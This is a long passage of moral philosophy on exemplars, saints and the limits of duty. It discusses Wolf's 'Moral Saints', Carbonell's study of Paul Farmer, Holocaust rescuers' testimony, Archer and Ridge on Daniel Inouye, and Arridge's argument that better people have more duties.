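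Vaccarezza's division of labour is attractive and explains how someone can admire the MSF doctor without being obliged to do the same. But it assumes that we can already tell ordinary virtue from saintly virtue. A follower of Singer could say that anyone with ordinary compassion would give away most of their salary. We can't refute him by describing a wise person, because he will describe that person differently.

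Croce lowers the standard further, so that teachers can use exemplars who lack virtue but act well despite temptation. In one example, Dave commutes on a train full of tourists who keep asking him for directions. He finds them annoying and would like to pretend he doesn't speak their language, but he usually helps. In another, a pupil finds something a classmate has lost, wants to keep it, and gives it back. Saints may discourage children by being so far above them, while Dave and the pupil show them how someone with the wrong feelings can still do the right thing. They would also be better exemplars for Johnson's liar than a person who has never been tempted to lie.

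Croce offers this as a proposal about education and leaves Zagzebski's moral theory as it is. Neither of his exemplars defines a duty. We already know that the pupil should return the lost property, which is why we think well of him for resisting the temptation to keep it. The pupil sets a realistic standard to aspire to for children who don't yet find honesty easy.

### A doctor as exemplar

In *Exemplarist medical ethics*, Daly (2024) applies Zagzebski's theory to everyday medicine. Medical ethics has concentrated on dilemmas, such as whether a doctor may relieve a dying patient's pain with drugs that could shorten his life. The usual principles help with those but give little guidance on most of the decisions doctors make in a day. Daly proposes that doctors learn from exemplars by talking problems through with them (dialogue), acting as they act (emulation), or working out what they would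 decide in the doctor's place (substituted judgement).

His main example is Jim O'Connell, the subject of Tracy Kidder's 2023 book *Rough Sleepers*. O'Connell has treated homeless people in Boston since 1985. In an interview reproduced by the Jubilee Centre (2023), he describes seeing patients under bridges and on park benches as visiting them in their homes.

A homeless man with an infected foot might come to the hospital in Leeds, swear at the doctor and want to leave before she has dressed the wound. Under a textbook principle, she should respect his choice if he is capable of making one. From O'Connell's example she might learn something more practical that she can do without leaving the hospital, which is to treat the man as courteously as she would if she were a guest in his house.

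Johnson's objection still applies. Suppose she is at the end of a long shift and about to lose her temper. In her place, O'Connell might sit down and keep talking, but that would go badly if she tried it in her state. She should probably fetch a colleague. If she could ask O'Connell, he could take her exhaustion into account and advise her to get help. Dialogue is therefore safer than emulation for people who do not yet have the exemplar's patience. Substituted judgement works as well as dialogue only if she imagines him advising her rather than taking her place.

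The doctor already owes her patient competent and respectful treatment, because she has taken on his care. O'Connell's example can show her more clearly what that duty involves, and in this limited way he helps to set a standard of duty. But if she admires his four decades of work on the streets enough to volunteer at a hostel one evening a week, she is taking him as a standard of aspiration. Daly's three methods do not imply that a colleague who goes home to her children has failed in a duty.

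## Whether a saint's life is worth wanting

If the doctor in Leeds volunteers at a hostel one evening a week, she takes a small part of O'Connell's life as her model. In *Moral Saints*, Susan Wolf (1982) rejected the common view that taking the whole of such a life as a model would be a fine ambition, though not a duty. She did not know whether there were any moral saints, but she was glad that neither she nor the people she cared about most were among them.

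### Wolf's case against moral perfection

Urmson would call the plague doctor a saint regardless of how she spent her time off. Wolf uses the word more strictly, for someone whose every action is as morally good as possible. Commitment to the welfare of other people or of society as a whole must dominate this person's life. Wolf describes a Loving Saint, who finds his happiness in other people's, and a Rational Saint, who gives up his own. She thinks the two would look alike from outside, since both would be patient, even-tempered and very reluctant to think badly of anyone.

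Both would also miss a great deal. A saint who spends all his time feeding the hungry has none left for reading Victorian novels, playing the oboe or improving his backhand. Nobody needs any particular one of these, but Wolf finds a life with nothing of the kind "strangely barren". Even with more time, a saint would have trouble with sarcastic wit, which she argues involves some resignation about human failings, because he must keep trying to put them right. He couldn't comfortably enjoy elaborate French cooking either, because he would have to justify the labour against all the other good it might have done. He may play golf if a good game will secure a big donation to Oxfam, but he cannot take it up for its own sake, so such pleasures can only be "happy accidents" for him.

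Wolf distinguishes saints from Olympic swimmers and concert pianists, who also give up a lot. She argues that a swimmer simply wants one thing more than the others, while a saint's desire to be as good as possible has authority over every other desire. She suspects that a Loving Saint who cheerfully cancels his fishing trip never really loved fishing, and that a Rational Saint who loves it and never goes may hate himself. This is speculation, and Wolf does not examine any actual saint's life to support it.

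Wolf considers the suspicion that saints put us off because they show up our own faults. She concedes that this explains some of the discomfort and is no criticism of saints. But she argues that some of what the saint lacks, such as Groucho Marx's comedy or a great chef's skill, is good as well as enjoyable, and that we are right to want people to strive for it. She calls the standpoint from which we judge what kind of person it would be good to be "the point of view of individual perfection". From that standpoint, she thinks, the answer to how moral a person should be is not "as much as possible". She considers Mother Teresa a morally better person than the actress Katharine Hepburn, but thinks it just as rational and good to take Hepburn as a role model.

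This conclusion concerns aspiration, though Wolf adds that any plausible moral theory must make room for supererogation, because morality itself gives us reasons to want people to lead lives that are not morally perfect. Singer need not accept that step, since he could agree that a life with no time for the oboe is drab and still hold that people must live it while children are dying. Wolf even admits that the happiness a well-rounded life adds is "pathetically small" beside what the same person could do for the sick and starving, so the drabness gives a utilitarian no good reason to abandon utilitarianism. If the doctor in Leeds has a duty to go abroad, she still has it even if staying home would make her a more interesting person.

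### Saints who take naps

The philosopher Robert Adams (1984), in *Saints*, thought that Wolf had confused being as good a person as possible with doing the best possible thing every time. Someone who naps for half an hour when she could have been examining her conscience is not a worse person for it. Adams thinks this mistake accounts for much of what is unattractive in Wolf's portrait. Albert Schweitzer kept a piano at his mission in Africa and played it even before he realised that keeping up his skill would help him raise money. Unlike the golf game in Wolf's example, which helps secure a donation, his playing at first had no charitable purpose, and nobody thinks less of him for it.

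Adams also points out that the people we usually call saints were rarely dull. Francis of Assisi was eccentric, Gandhi offended people by being very truthful instead of very nice, and both inspired others to leave everything and follow them. This counts against the charge that saints are bland, but charisma is poor evidence of a good life. Jean Vanier inspired many admirers, and inquiries later found that he had sexually abused women.

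Adams thinks saints can rest because they believe that divine goodness is more than adequate to every need, so they don't have to meet every need themselves. In his view, God loves beauty as well as justice, so a person could serve God by composing, and Bach might have been a saint. He grants that Gandhi could hardly have been a world-class violinist as well. He also agrees with Wolf that morality, as she understands it, is too narrow to deserve anyone's total devotion, and he calls such devotion idolatry.

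The point about naps is persuasive without theology, but the explanation is less help to an unbelieving doctor who thinks nobody will treat her patients if she rests. If Bach counts as a saint, sainthood becomes more attractive partly because it no longer requires devoting one's life to other people's welfare.

### Paul Farmer's life

In *What Moral Saints Look Like*, Carbonell (2009) compared Wolf's portrait of a moral saint with Paul Farmer, an American doctor who devoted his life to other people's welfare. She relied on the journalist Tracy Kidder's *Mountains Beyond Mountains* (2003), which follows Farmer at work in Boston and Haiti.

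Farmer spent much of his childhood in an old bus in a trailer park, and later lived on a boat moored off Florida's Gulf Coast. He earned a medical degree and a doctorate in anthropology at Harvard, though he missed most of his classes to work at a clinic he was building in rural Haiti. According to an obituary that Portside republished, he and several friends founded the charity Partners In Health in 1987, and a Boston builder eventually gave it $1 million in seed money.

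By 1999 the charity's medical complex in the village of Cange was treating about 175,000 patients a year, roughly as many as Kidder's local hospital in Massachusetts. It spent about $1.5 million, compared with the American hospital's budget of $60 million. Nobody in the area the charity's health workers covered had died of tuberculosis since 1988. Farmer had helped bring this about with a study he designed while still a student. He gave two groups of tuberculosis patients the same free treatment, but one group also received regular home visits and a little money each month for food, child care and transport. Everyone in that group recovered, compared with 48 percent of the other. Nearly all the patients believed that sorcery caused the disease, but this belief made no apparent difference to their recovery. From then on, every tuberculosis patient in the area received the visits and about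 five dollars a month.

Harvard and its teaching hospital paid Farmer about $125,000 a year. The charity's bookkeeper cashed his pay cheques, paid his bills and his mother's mortgage, and kept the rest for the charity. He also gave the charity his entire $220,000 MacArthur "genius grant". Much later he gave away the million-dollar Berggruen Prize. The National Catholic Reporter's *Dr. Paul Farmer, aka Kenosis Man, emptied himself* quotes his joke that he had been a millionaire "for almost a week". In Cange he had a small house without hot water, and he slept about four hours a night at most. "There's always somebody not getting treatment. I can't stand that," he told Kidder.

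His devotion also affected the people closest to him. Ophelia Dahl, one of the charity's founders, refused to marry him. LitCharts' *Mountains Beyond Mountains*, a study guide to Kidder's book, says she wrote to him that she loved him, but that his devotion to the poor, which she admired most, also drove her away, and that she felt unable to keep up. In 1996 Farmer married Didi Bertrand, who came from Cange. By 2000 she and their two-year-old daughter were spending the academic year in Paris, where Bertrand was finishing her studies in anthropology. When friends told Farmer he should see more of them, he would answer, "But I don't have any patients in Paris." While Kidder was with him in Haiti, he phoned them at least once a day, and he obviously missed them.

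Farmer died in his sleep in Rwanda in 2022, aged 62. WHYY's *Global health champion Dr. Paul Farmer has died* reports that he had been teaching there at a medical school he had helped to found, and his wife and three children survived him. According to Commonweal, he was treating patients the day before.

### Which of Wolf's predictions hold

Wolf was wrong that a moral saint would lack a sarcastic wit, because Farmer had one. When a patient brought him unpasteurised milk in a dirty bottle with a corncob stopper, he thanked her warmly in Creole, then told Kidder in English, "I can't wait to drink it." Before giving two speeches in Cuba, he said one was about treating tuberculosis and HIV and the other about "why life sucks". Carbonell observes that Farmer was pessimistic without being resigned, since he joked about conditions he was working to change. He was also willing to offend people,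 and on the evening Kidder met him, he was lecturing an American army captain about which side the United States was taking in Haiti.

Farmer also didn't try to make every act do the most good. One Christmas he brought a homeless patient with a drink problem a gift-wrapped six-pack of beer. He prescribed about two hundred dollars' worth of a nutritional drink for a starving boy and said he would take "great pleasure in violating the principle of cost-efficacy". A strict maximiser would first have asked how many other children the money could treat.

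The prediction that morality would crowd out other interests holds up much better. Farmer enjoyed good wine, action films and *People* magazine, which he claimed kept him in touch with his patients. Carbonell adds that Farmer's work gave him hobbies such as travel, foreign languages and the study of religion, but Wolf had already allowed for interests that a saint picks up by happy accident. Farmer's garden is a better counterexample. He had planted some forty species around the house in Cange, and one night he showed Kidder a new fern, which he called healthy, "The way a patient should be," before going back to a pile of medical studies.

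Farmer attracted friends wherever he worked, but Kidder drifted out of touch with him for five years after their first dinner, mainly, Kidder later thought, because Farmer disturbed him. In Haiti, Farmer sometimes annoyed Kidder, who felt he could never be sorry enough to satisfy him. By Wolf's own reasoning, such discomfort is no criticism of the saint. Dahl's refusal is harder to dismiss, because she was deciding whether to share Farmer's life and turned it down although she admired him.

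Farmer told The Harvard Crimson in *Intensive Treatment* that the manuscript of Kidder's book made him feel "a bit over-exposed" and that Kidder did not offer to change anything, so the book isn't authorised flattery. But a writer looking for a subject is likely to choose a charming one. Farmer's case shows that a person can be extraordinarily good without being bland, but not how many equally devoted people are dull, since few of them will have biographers.

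### Caring about patients and caring about morality

Carbonell thinks Wolf's saint seems tiresome because his passion is for morality itself. If asked what he was doing today, he would say "morally good things", while Farmer would say he was seeing patients. She allows that one person can care about both morality and the people he helps, and that fighting an injustice may require recognising it as one. She thinks people are repelled by someone who cares more about being good than about those he helps.

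Farmer's remarks complicate this a little. He told Kidder that when people called him a saint, he thought it inaccurate but felt he had to work harder, "Because a saint would be a great thing to be." He evidently wanted to be good as well as wanting his patients to recover, and this doesn't seem to have made him any duller.

Carbonell also argues that Wolf's saint would defeat his own purpose. He would waste time working out which act was best, and if he never relaxed he would burn out and help fewer people. A sensible saint would therefore play golf after all, and would need to enjoy it for its own sake or it would not refresh him. Wolf had anticipated part of this objection and replied that the saint would still have to be willing to drop the game whenever it stopped serving the general good, which would make his attachment to it weak and rather peculiar.

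A person can be deeply attached to something and still be willing to stop doing it. An oboist who would leave a concert to help an injured stranger may love music as much as anyone in the orchestra. Farmer's problem was how often he had to stop. He set his other interests aside more because so many people near him in Haiti had no doctor than because he was indifferent to them. With fewer untreated patients, he might have spent more time in his garden.

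### Where moral value ends

Liam Ryan raises a different problem in *Hip to Be Square* (2023). He argues that Wolf never makes clear which values are non-moral, so she cannot say that a life rich in moral values is barren. He asks why reading a book alone should be more enjoyable than reading it to someone else. A person who travels, teaches children to read and tells jokes while treating the sick may be living as full a life as an oboist. Ryan accepts that moral concerns crowded out others in Farmer's life, but says that Farmer would not want it otherwise.

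Wolf does not need a sharp boundary, since there are clear cases on either side. Reading to a child may be both generous and enjoyable, but it doesn't develop a skill such as playing the oboe. Farmer's contentment doesn't answer her either, because her Loving Saint is also content. She asks which interests it would be good for a person to have, whether or not he misses the ones he lacks.

The unclear boundary matters more for Farmer's family. If a father's time with his small daughter is a non-moral good, then Farmer gave up something precious for morality, much as Wolf would predict. But a father plausibly owes his child some of his time. If so, Farmer's long absences may have been a moral failing as well as a personal loss, which would mean he was not as morally good as possible. His wife had her own reasons for living in Paris, so it would be unfair to blame him for the whole separation.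 Still, his contentment with the arrangement doesn't settle whether he owed his family more.

Ryan suggests that moral saints might be good for a society even if not everyone should want to be one. Anyone trapped in a burning building would be glad to see a saint arrive, even one who had never developed her other talents. This seems right, and Wolf could accept it, since she never denies that saints do a great deal of good.

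Carbonell concedes that a person who responded only to moral reasons, if that is what Wolf means, would be robotic and humourless, but she doubts that a human being could be like that. Wolf's argument against maximisers therefore still holds, but few if any of the people we admire are maximisers. Against someone like Farmer, Wolf can say only that even a very attractive saint misses things it is good to have, so a reasonable person may prefer another kind of life. She gives no reason to think that people who want a life like his are making a mistake.

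The doctor in Leeds might want only part of a life like Farmer's. He told his students that good clinicians never let a patient know they are in a hurry, and she could try that on her next shift. In Cange, it meant that some patients waited most of the day to see him and he rarely left his office before dark.

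## What exemplars say about their own duty

Paul Farmer thought it inaccurate to call him a saint. Many exemplars go further and deny that they did anything beyond their duty. Jane Haining, the matron of a Church of Scotland mission school in Budapest, looked after about fifty orphaned girls. She was on leave in Scotland when the Second World War began and travelled back to them. She refused to leave when the Church asked her to in 1940, and refused again when it ordered its missionaries home after Germany invaded Hungary in 1944. She reportedly said, "I will continue to do my duty and stick to my post." The Gestapo arrested her and sent her to Auschwitz, where she died that year, aged 47.

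Most people who hear her story would say she did far more than anyone could have demanded of her. Exemplars describe their acts as duties, while onlookers describe the same acts as optional, though both agree that the acts were good. Carbonell calls this the agent-observer disparity. If the exemplars are right, and duty requires the same of everyone, the doctor in Leeds may be acting wrongly by staying at home. Otherwise, either exemplars are mistaken about their duty or they have duties that other people don't.

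### What rescuers told interviewers

Much of the testimony comes from people who helped Jews escape the Holocaust. Samuel and Pearl Oliner interviewed 406 of them for *The Altruistic Personality* (1988). *Virtue, Reasons, And Moral Methodology* (Arridge 2025) quotes the Oliners' finding that rescuers saw helping as "a compelling obligation they owed to others generally". The political scientist Kristen Monroe interviewed a smaller group at length and reported that all of them insisted there had been no choice to make. Otto Springer, who saved over a hundred Jews before the Nazis caught him and sent him to a concentration camp, said, "I felt I had to do it." When an interviewer asked John Weidner, of the Dutch resistance, whether his actions had been extraordinary, he replied, "Absolutely not. I did my duty. That is all."

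The Oliners found nearly all their rescuers through Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial authority, which honours non-Jews who risked their lives to save Jews without being paid. Monroe recruited rescuers in much the same way. Because Yad Vashem relies heavily on survivors' testimony, the interviewees very likely did what they described. But most of them had already been selected for their unselfish motives. Rescuers whom the Nazis killed, like Haining, could not take part.

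The interviews are good evidence of how rescuers understood their conduct some forty years later, but weaker evidence of what they thought when they decided to help, since decades of retelling can make a frightened, hesitant decision seem inevitable. Interviews with rescuers also cannot show how many other people felt the same duty and did nothing. The Oliners did interview 126 non-rescuers, but such people have an obvious motive to forget that they felt obliged to help.

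It is also unclear how much of this testimony is about duty. Margot, one of Monroe's interviewees, sheltered people in the Netherlands for most of the war. The Gestapo arrested her six times, and she often had to live apart from her family to protect them. Monroe repeatedly asked her how she had decided to do it. "I don't make a choice," Margot said. "It comes, and it's there." A father who pulls his toddler out of the road might say the same, and he would be describing how he acted rather than what morality required. *Supererogation, Sacrifice and The Limits of Duty* notes that many of the Oliners' rescuers said they could not have forgiven themselves for refusing. Margot, however, told Monroe that this had nothing to do with it.

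Some rescuers said that they had done what everybody should do. Arridge thinks they meant that everyone would do it in an ideal world, because they seldom blamed people who hadn't. That would fit the view in *Heroes and Jerks* that a person sometimes should be a hero even though morality doesn't require it. Another rescuer said that anyone would have done the same in his place, but most people did not. Still, some exemplars clearly believe that morality required them to act. Weidner and Haining used the word "duty", and rescuers who were asked for their reasons talked about other people's needs and a common humanity.

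### Whether exemplars are mistaken

Urmson thought that if his soldier had survived the grenade and said he had only done his duty, his modesty would have been so extreme as to seem false, because he would know he had done more. Annas objects that this makes heroes either rather dim or dishonest about what they have done. Arridge adds that modest people keep quiet about their achievements rather than lie about them. Politeness might explain a few words at a medal ceremony, but it is a poor explanation of what Margot repeatedly told an interviewer who plainly found it hard to believe.

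In *The heroism paradox*, Archer and Ridge (2015) accept that exemplars are sincere but argue that some are wrong about their duty. Their main example is Daniel Inouye, an American officer who led an attack on a ridge in Italy in April 1945. He crawled to within five yards of a machine gun and destroyed it with grenades, then went on fighting after a sniper wounded him. When an exploding grenade shattered his right arm, he refused evacuation and kept directing his platoon. Sixty-five years later he said he'd had "my job, my obligation and my mission to accomplish".

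Archer and Ridge compare him with an imaginary "Wise Inouye", who does the same things but correctly believes that they go beyond his duty. They find each of these claims plausible:

1. Wise Inouye is not a more virtuous person overall than the real one.
2. Wise Inouye has more moral wisdom, which is a virtue.
3. The two men don't differ in any other virtue or vice.
4. If two people differ only in that one has more of some virtue, that person is more virtuous overall.

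The last three claims imply that the first is false, so at least one of the four must be false. Archer and Ridge reject the third. They think the real Inouye has more of a virtue they call moral depth, which involves identifying so completely with a moral cause that its success becomes part of what one wants for oneself. Wise Inouye can tell his regiment's goals from his own because he is less wholehearted about them, so he has more wisdom but less moral depth.

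Archer and Ridge support this with a study of 23 moral exemplars by the psychologists Anne Colby and William Damon. The exemplars included Suzie Valdez, who devoted her life to feeding poor people in Ciudad Juárez, and Virginia Durr, a civil rights activist who said of her commitment that "there were no choices to make". Colby and Damon found that the exemplars saw little conflict between their own interests and their moral goals, and acted with great certainty. In 2011 Jeremy Frimer and colleagues also found that exemplars had combined their interests and moral goals more fully than a comparison group had. On Archer and Ridge's account, such people get so carried away by a cause that they overlook their own sacrifices, and so don't notice that they were entitled to refuse. They don't expect the same of others because they know that other people don't share their commitment to the cause.

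If exemplars want nothing for themselves apart from the cause, perhaps they lose nothing by serving it, and their acts are duties after all. Archer and Ridge reply that devotion to a cause doesn't remove every loss. However much Inouye cared about his regiment, pain and disability were still bad for him.

Inouye is a doubtful example, because an officer leading an attack has duties that civilians don't, and it is not obvious where those duties end. The explanation also fits some exemplars better than others. Margot told Monroe that she had wondered about her children while in prison, so she evidently knew what she was risking.

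Arridge makes a more general objection: many philosophers think of virtue as a kind of expertise, and it would be odd if being a moral expert involved being wrong about one's duties. But a person can be expert in one part of morality and not another. A nurse may notice before anyone else on the ward that a patient is in pain, yet be no better than her colleagues at judging how much unpaid overtime the hospital may expect of her. Similarly, exemplars may be very good at seeing what other people need without being especially good at judging how much others could demand of them.

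### Whether exemplars know better

Susan Hale denied that these abilities can be separated so easily. In *Against Supererogation* (1991), she argued that we call people saints partly because we take their moral sensibilities more seriously than our own. She wrote that even if compassion doesn't help anyone sort acts into duties and extras, having less of it can hardly be an advantage. She also thought that ordinary judgements about duty are unstable. Someone who reads about Haining may feel for a moment that he ought to live like that, then go back to thinking her conduct optional.

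Stephen Finlay adds two reasons for trusting exemplars in *Too Much Morality* (2007). People with strong moral commitments are more likely to have thought carefully about what morality requires. People who do less have a motive to deceive themselves, because nobody likes to think they are acting wrongly, and living like a saint would be very inconvenient. Carbonell gives a different reason, which is that exemplars know firsthand what such sacrifices are like.

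The charge of self-deception is serious. A consultant on £110,000 a year who concludes that she has no duty to give any of it away should wonder why she finds the arguments so convincing. But exemplars have motives too. A rescuer who put her own children in danger for strangers may find it easier to live with if she believes that she had no alternative. Finlay's other point is hard to reconcile with the interviews. "I swear to God, I never even gave it one moment's thought," Margot told Monroe. People who act without deliberating may still see clearly that someone needs help, but acting this way is hardly a sign of long reflection on the limits of duty.

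Hale's argument also depends on asking exemplars only about themselves. If we should trust their judgement of their own duty, we should also trust their judgement of other people's, and most of them judge others much as the rest of us do. Rescuers rarely condemned neighbours who had taken no one in. They may have been making allowances, but if their own sense of obligation is evidence that everyone had a duty to help, their reluctance to blame their neighbours is at least as good evidence that those neighbours had no such duty.

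Annas thinks it is unsatisfactory to take heroes as models while rejecting what they say about their own actions. But she doesn't conclude that everyone has a duty to do what heroes do, because a theory that treats nearly all of us as failures would be impossible to live by. Her example is Le Chambon, a small French town whose inhabitants sheltered Jews during the German occupation and said afterwards that they had done what anyone should. Annas accepts their account, and thinks they kept up the ordinary bravery and generosity that many French people had shown in peacetime, even when doing so became dangerous. Most others did not, although she doesn't think we are in a position to blame them.

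Annas contrasts two heroes of the *Iliad*. Achilles is the best of the Greek warriors, and nobody becomes like him by trying. Hector is a decent man who has to defend his city in a war he never wanted. She thinks moral heroes are like Hector. They inspire us to stay as good as we already are when our circumstances get worse, and it would be foolish to go looking for danger to be like them.

This is a sensible way to learn from Le Chambon, where the refugees came to people's doors. On this view, the doctor in Leeds should stay at her post if an epidemic reached Yorkshire. The view is less helpful in the case of her former colleague. Annas counts people who volunteer to help where they are needed among her Hectors, but she also says such heroes face situations they have not chosen, and an MSF doctor has chosen hers. Ordinary decency under pressure doesn't explain why someone safe in Leeds would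 apply for a post in a war zone, or settle whether she ought to.

### Duties that depend on character

Andrew Flescher holds that both sides are right. In *Heroes, Saints, and Ordinary Morality* (2003), he argues that heroes don't exceed their duty, because their sense of duty is larger than other people's and keeps growing. He thinks ordinary people ought to improve, but don't have a hero's duties until they become more like one. The philosopher A. I. Melden had argued in 1984 that saints are a radically different sort of person and have different obligations. Arridge objects that neither explains why a difference in character should change a person's duties.

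Lawrence Blum's explanation is instead that a person's duties depend partly on the moral standards of the people around her, so sheltering refugees could be a duty where everyone does it and optional elsewhere. This might explain the case of Le Chambon but, as Arridge points out, not that of Springer, who was surrounded by people who did nothing or worse.

Arridge tries to supply the missing explanation, and also sets it out in an article, *Morality Demands More Of You The Better You Are* (2025). The argument has three premises:

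1. A good act is optional when a person's self-interested reasons against it are strong enough to stop her moral reasons from making it a duty. Portmore's and Gert's theories both say something like this.
2. Selflessness is a virtue, and a selfless person cares less about some part of her own well-being the stronger the moral reasons are for giving it up.
3. The strength of a person's self-interested reason to protect some part of her well-being depends partly on how much she cares about it. If someone stops caring much about climbing mountains, she has less reason to spend her holidays in Snowdonia.

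It follows that selfless people have weaker reasons for refusing to make sacrifices. Arridge describes two people who pass a homeless person outside a shop where each plans to buy a snack. Both want the snack equally, but one of them thinks her own wish matters less once she notices that someone needs the money more. This weakens her reason to keep her change, so she may have a duty to hand it over while the other shopper has none.

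The same reasoning applies to a larger sacrifice, such as the doctor's choice between giving a tenth of her income and leaving for a year of relief work. Going came to −20 overall (a moral reason of 40 minus a reason of 60 against going), and giving a tenth came to 7, so under Portmore's rule she could stay. Suppose a more selfless colleague would be just as frightened, tired and far from home, but cares much less about all this when people are dying, so her reason against going is only 25. Going then comes to 15 overall, which is more than 7, and it still has the stronger moral reason, so giving a tenth becomes wrong for her and she has to go. She could truthfully say "I had to," and the first doctor would also be telling the truth if she said she didn't have to.

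The result is still odd. Suppose the doctor in Leeds gives a tenth of her income for ten years and gradually becomes less attached to her comforts. On the day her reason against going falls below 33, she starts to act wrongly, although she is a better person than she used to be and does the same as she did the day before. A colleague who has remained selfish does nothing wrong by staying, which is the kind of unfairness Archer objected to.

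Arridge accepts that the selfless doctor would deserve blame for staying, but argues that hardly anyone would be entitled to blame her, since people no better than she is would be hypocrites to do so. That may be a good reason for her neighbours to keep quiet, but it would not apply to a refugee whom Springer had turned away, who would have had a grievance of his own. Arridge also compares the doctor to a promising pupil whose teacher is harder on her than on a weak one for not doing her homework. But the teacher set both pupils the same homework, so the comparison makes it easier to believe that blame should vary with character but does little to show that duty does.

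The theory might also seem to reward selfishness, since the most selfish people would have the fewest duties. Arridge replies that caring about something can strengthen a reason only up to a point, so nobody can escape morality by being selfish enough. Flescher's duty to improve would make escape harder still, because it would be wrong for a person to limit her obligations by refusing to become more generous. But if everyone has a duty to become the kind of person who must go, the saint's standard eventually applies to everyone.

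The theory's most troubling consequence is that people who have learned to discount their own interests would tend to have more duties. Arridge acknowledges that many societies teach women to do this, and that women would therefore tend to have more duties than men. Arridge calls this a form of exploitation and blames the upbringing, not the theory. It seems better to doubt the third premise, because a woman who has learned to ignore her exhaustion is still exhausted and has as much reason to rest as a man who complains of his.

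The climbing example makes the premise look stronger than it is. Someone who no longer cares about mountains would enjoy a climbing holiday less, so she has less reason to go. But dying or losing an arm, which rescuers risked, is not much less bad for someone who doesn't mind it. Arridge claims only that caring makes some difference. For the doctor's duty to change, her not caring would have to remove almost half of her reason for staying safe. That is plausible when she is giving up the comforts of home, but much less so when she is risking her life.

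### Artists who had to

Even someone who trusts exemplars completely cannot get a general list of duties from them, because each one testifies only about what he or she did. A firefighter who says he had to enter a burning building has not said whether he must also give away his salary, and he may be too frightened to face other dangers. A woman who has spent her life nursing the poor may take no special interest in animals. Their testimony gives no reason to think they would all agree that every saintly or heroic act is a duty.

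Such an argument would also be hard to limit, because artists talk in the same way. The sculptor Anne Truitt wrote in her journal that she could not help doing her work, which felt as vital to her as breathing. James Graham, the singer of the Scottish band The Twilight Sad, said that they made music "because we have to". Marlon Brando called it the actor's duty to grasp the full significance of life. In Somerset Maugham's novel *The Moon and Sixpence*, a painter modelled on Paul Gauguin leaves his wife and children and explains that he has to paint, as a drowning man has to get out of the water.

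Nobody concludes that everyone has a duty to be an artist, though everything that Hale, Annas and Finlay say in favour of moral exemplars applies to these artists too. These artists are more sensitive to beauty than most people, and have probably thought harder about what art requires. It is a little strange to admire their dedication while thinking that it rests on a mistake. The rest of us also have a selfish motive for believing that we have no duty to practise the cello for six hours a day. But no one could devote a whole life to art and also a whole life to the poor.

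A better explanation is that both kinds of exemplar are describing what their ideals require of them. A person who has committed herself to protecting children can't abandon them when soldiers arrive and still be the person she set out to be. Someone with other commitments could leave without betraying her own ideals. This would explain why rescuers felt bound to help but seldom blamed others. The commitment might bind them because it is like a promise to themselves, or because giving it up would mean giving up who they are.

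The comparison shows that a strong feeling of having to do something doesn't prove that everyone has a duty to do it, but the comparison doesn't rule out such a duty. Truitt would have wronged nobody by giving up sculpture, whereas the lives of the people at a rescuer's door were at stake. Rescuers also gave different reasons from artists. Springer said he had come across things that "demanded my compassion", which is a remark about other people rather than about the sort of man he wanted to be.

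Haining's case fits the appeal to ideals least well. If she had stopped wanting to be a protector of children, the girls would have needed her just as much. She said that if they needed her in days of sunshine, they needed her far more in days of darkness. Years earlier she had taken on the care of children who had no parents, and this may have given her a real duty to them, even if it did not extend to dying with them. Many rescuers were in a similar position once they had hidden a family, because turning them out would probably have led to their deaths. Rescuers may therefore have had a duty to keep sheltering a family even if they had no duty to take them in. This explains part of what Haining and the rescuers said without supposing that better people have more duties.

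## What exemplars' lives reveal about bearable sacrifice

Even if exemplars are wrong about their duties, their lives are evidence of how much a person can give up. Carbonell (2012), in *The Ratcheting-Up Effect*, argues that this evidence can raise everyone else's duties. On her view, the doctor in Leeds might have no duty to do more than she does now, but acquire one by reading a book about Paul Farmer.

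Carbonell is interested in people who devote their lives to a moral project at real personal cost but have a more or less ordinary psychology. Besides Farmer, her main example is Susan Tom, a single mother in California whose family appeared in the 2003 documentary *My Flesh and Blood*. Tom had two children with her ex-husband and adopted more than a dozen others, all ill or disabled. Two had no legs, another had been scarred by a cot fire, and Anthony had a fatal disease that was destroying his skin and cartilage. Tom gave him the painful disinfecting baths he needed and ran the house with one daughter's help. She had no savings, no paid job and no time for a personal life, and she knew that the sickest children would die. Carbonell still describes a household full of laughter. One Halloween, one of the boys pretended to saw his sister, who had no legs, in half, with two stuffed legs lying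 next to her.

### How a saint could change what others must do

The argument begins from the same idea of duty as Darwall's:

1. A duty is something that people can reasonably demand of one another.
2. Nobody can reasonably demand an act of a person if it would be reasonable for her to believe that the act is too great a sacrifice.
3. Learning about a saint can change what it would be reasonable for her to believe about the sacrifice.
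4. So learning about a saint can give her a duty that she didn't have before.

The second premise relies on the claim that nobody has a duty to make an unreasonable sacrifice. It also relies on what Carbonell calls the knowledge condition, that a person has a duty only if it would be reasonable for her to believe she has it.

The invented figures for the doctor's year of relief work show how this could happen. Portmore's rule let her stay home because the sacrifice was 60, but she would have had to go if it were less than 33. Suppose the sacrifice would really be only 30, but her evidence supports an estimate of 60 because she expects to come home too depressed to work. Nobody can then reasonably demand that she go. Later she learns that several similar doctors came home tired but well, and she reasonably lowers her estimate to 30. She now has to go, although nothing about the work or the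 patients has changed.

This claim is about what people must do, not what they will do. If the argument is sound, the doctor acquires the duty even if she puts the book down and never thinks about it again.

Carbonell states the second premise in two ways, which give different results when the evidence is mixed. In the version above, a person has no duty if she could reasonably believe that the sacrifice is too great. In the other, she can have a duty as long as she could reasonably believe that it is *not* too great. After watching the film about Tom, one careful viewer may conclude that such a life is bearable and another that it isn't. Neither has a duty to live that way under the first version, but both could under the second. Evidence from other people's lives is usually mixed, so the example of saints would seldom add to anyone's duties under the first version but might often do so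 under the second.

### What Tom lost

Carbonell argues that Tom made a sacrifice even if she was happy and gained more from her family than she gave up for it. A sacrifice, on this view, is a gross loss of well-being, and gains elsewhere do not cancel it. A gymnastics prodigy who gains fitness, victories and a college scholarship has still given up her childhood. Similarly, Tom gave up adult relationships and financial security, however much joy the children brought her.

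However keenly someone feels a loss, it is a sacrifice only if other people can see that it affects something important to anyone's well-being, such as health or security. Nobody can justify refusing to save a life because it would mean giving up a milkshake. Carbonell still allows for unusual needs. Raymond, the autistic man in the film *Rain Man*, becomes so upset when he misses certain television programmes that he might hurt himself. Losing them would be a sacrifice for him, because anyone can understand the need to feel safe.

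This is a sensible account of sacrifice, but it limits what anyone can learn from Tom's life. If her losses count in full no matter how cheerfully she bears them, her cheerfulness doesn't show that they are smaller than they look. Viewers could have guessed without seeing the film that a mother of so many sick children has no evenings to herself. Carbonell accepts this, and says saints show only that such sacrifices are possible within a full life. The film can therefore correct beliefs about *further* losses. A viewer might have expected Tom to become depressed, emotionally numb or less caring towards her healthier children, all serious losses by Carbonell's standard, but she apparently avoided them.

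### From a saint to a $100 donor

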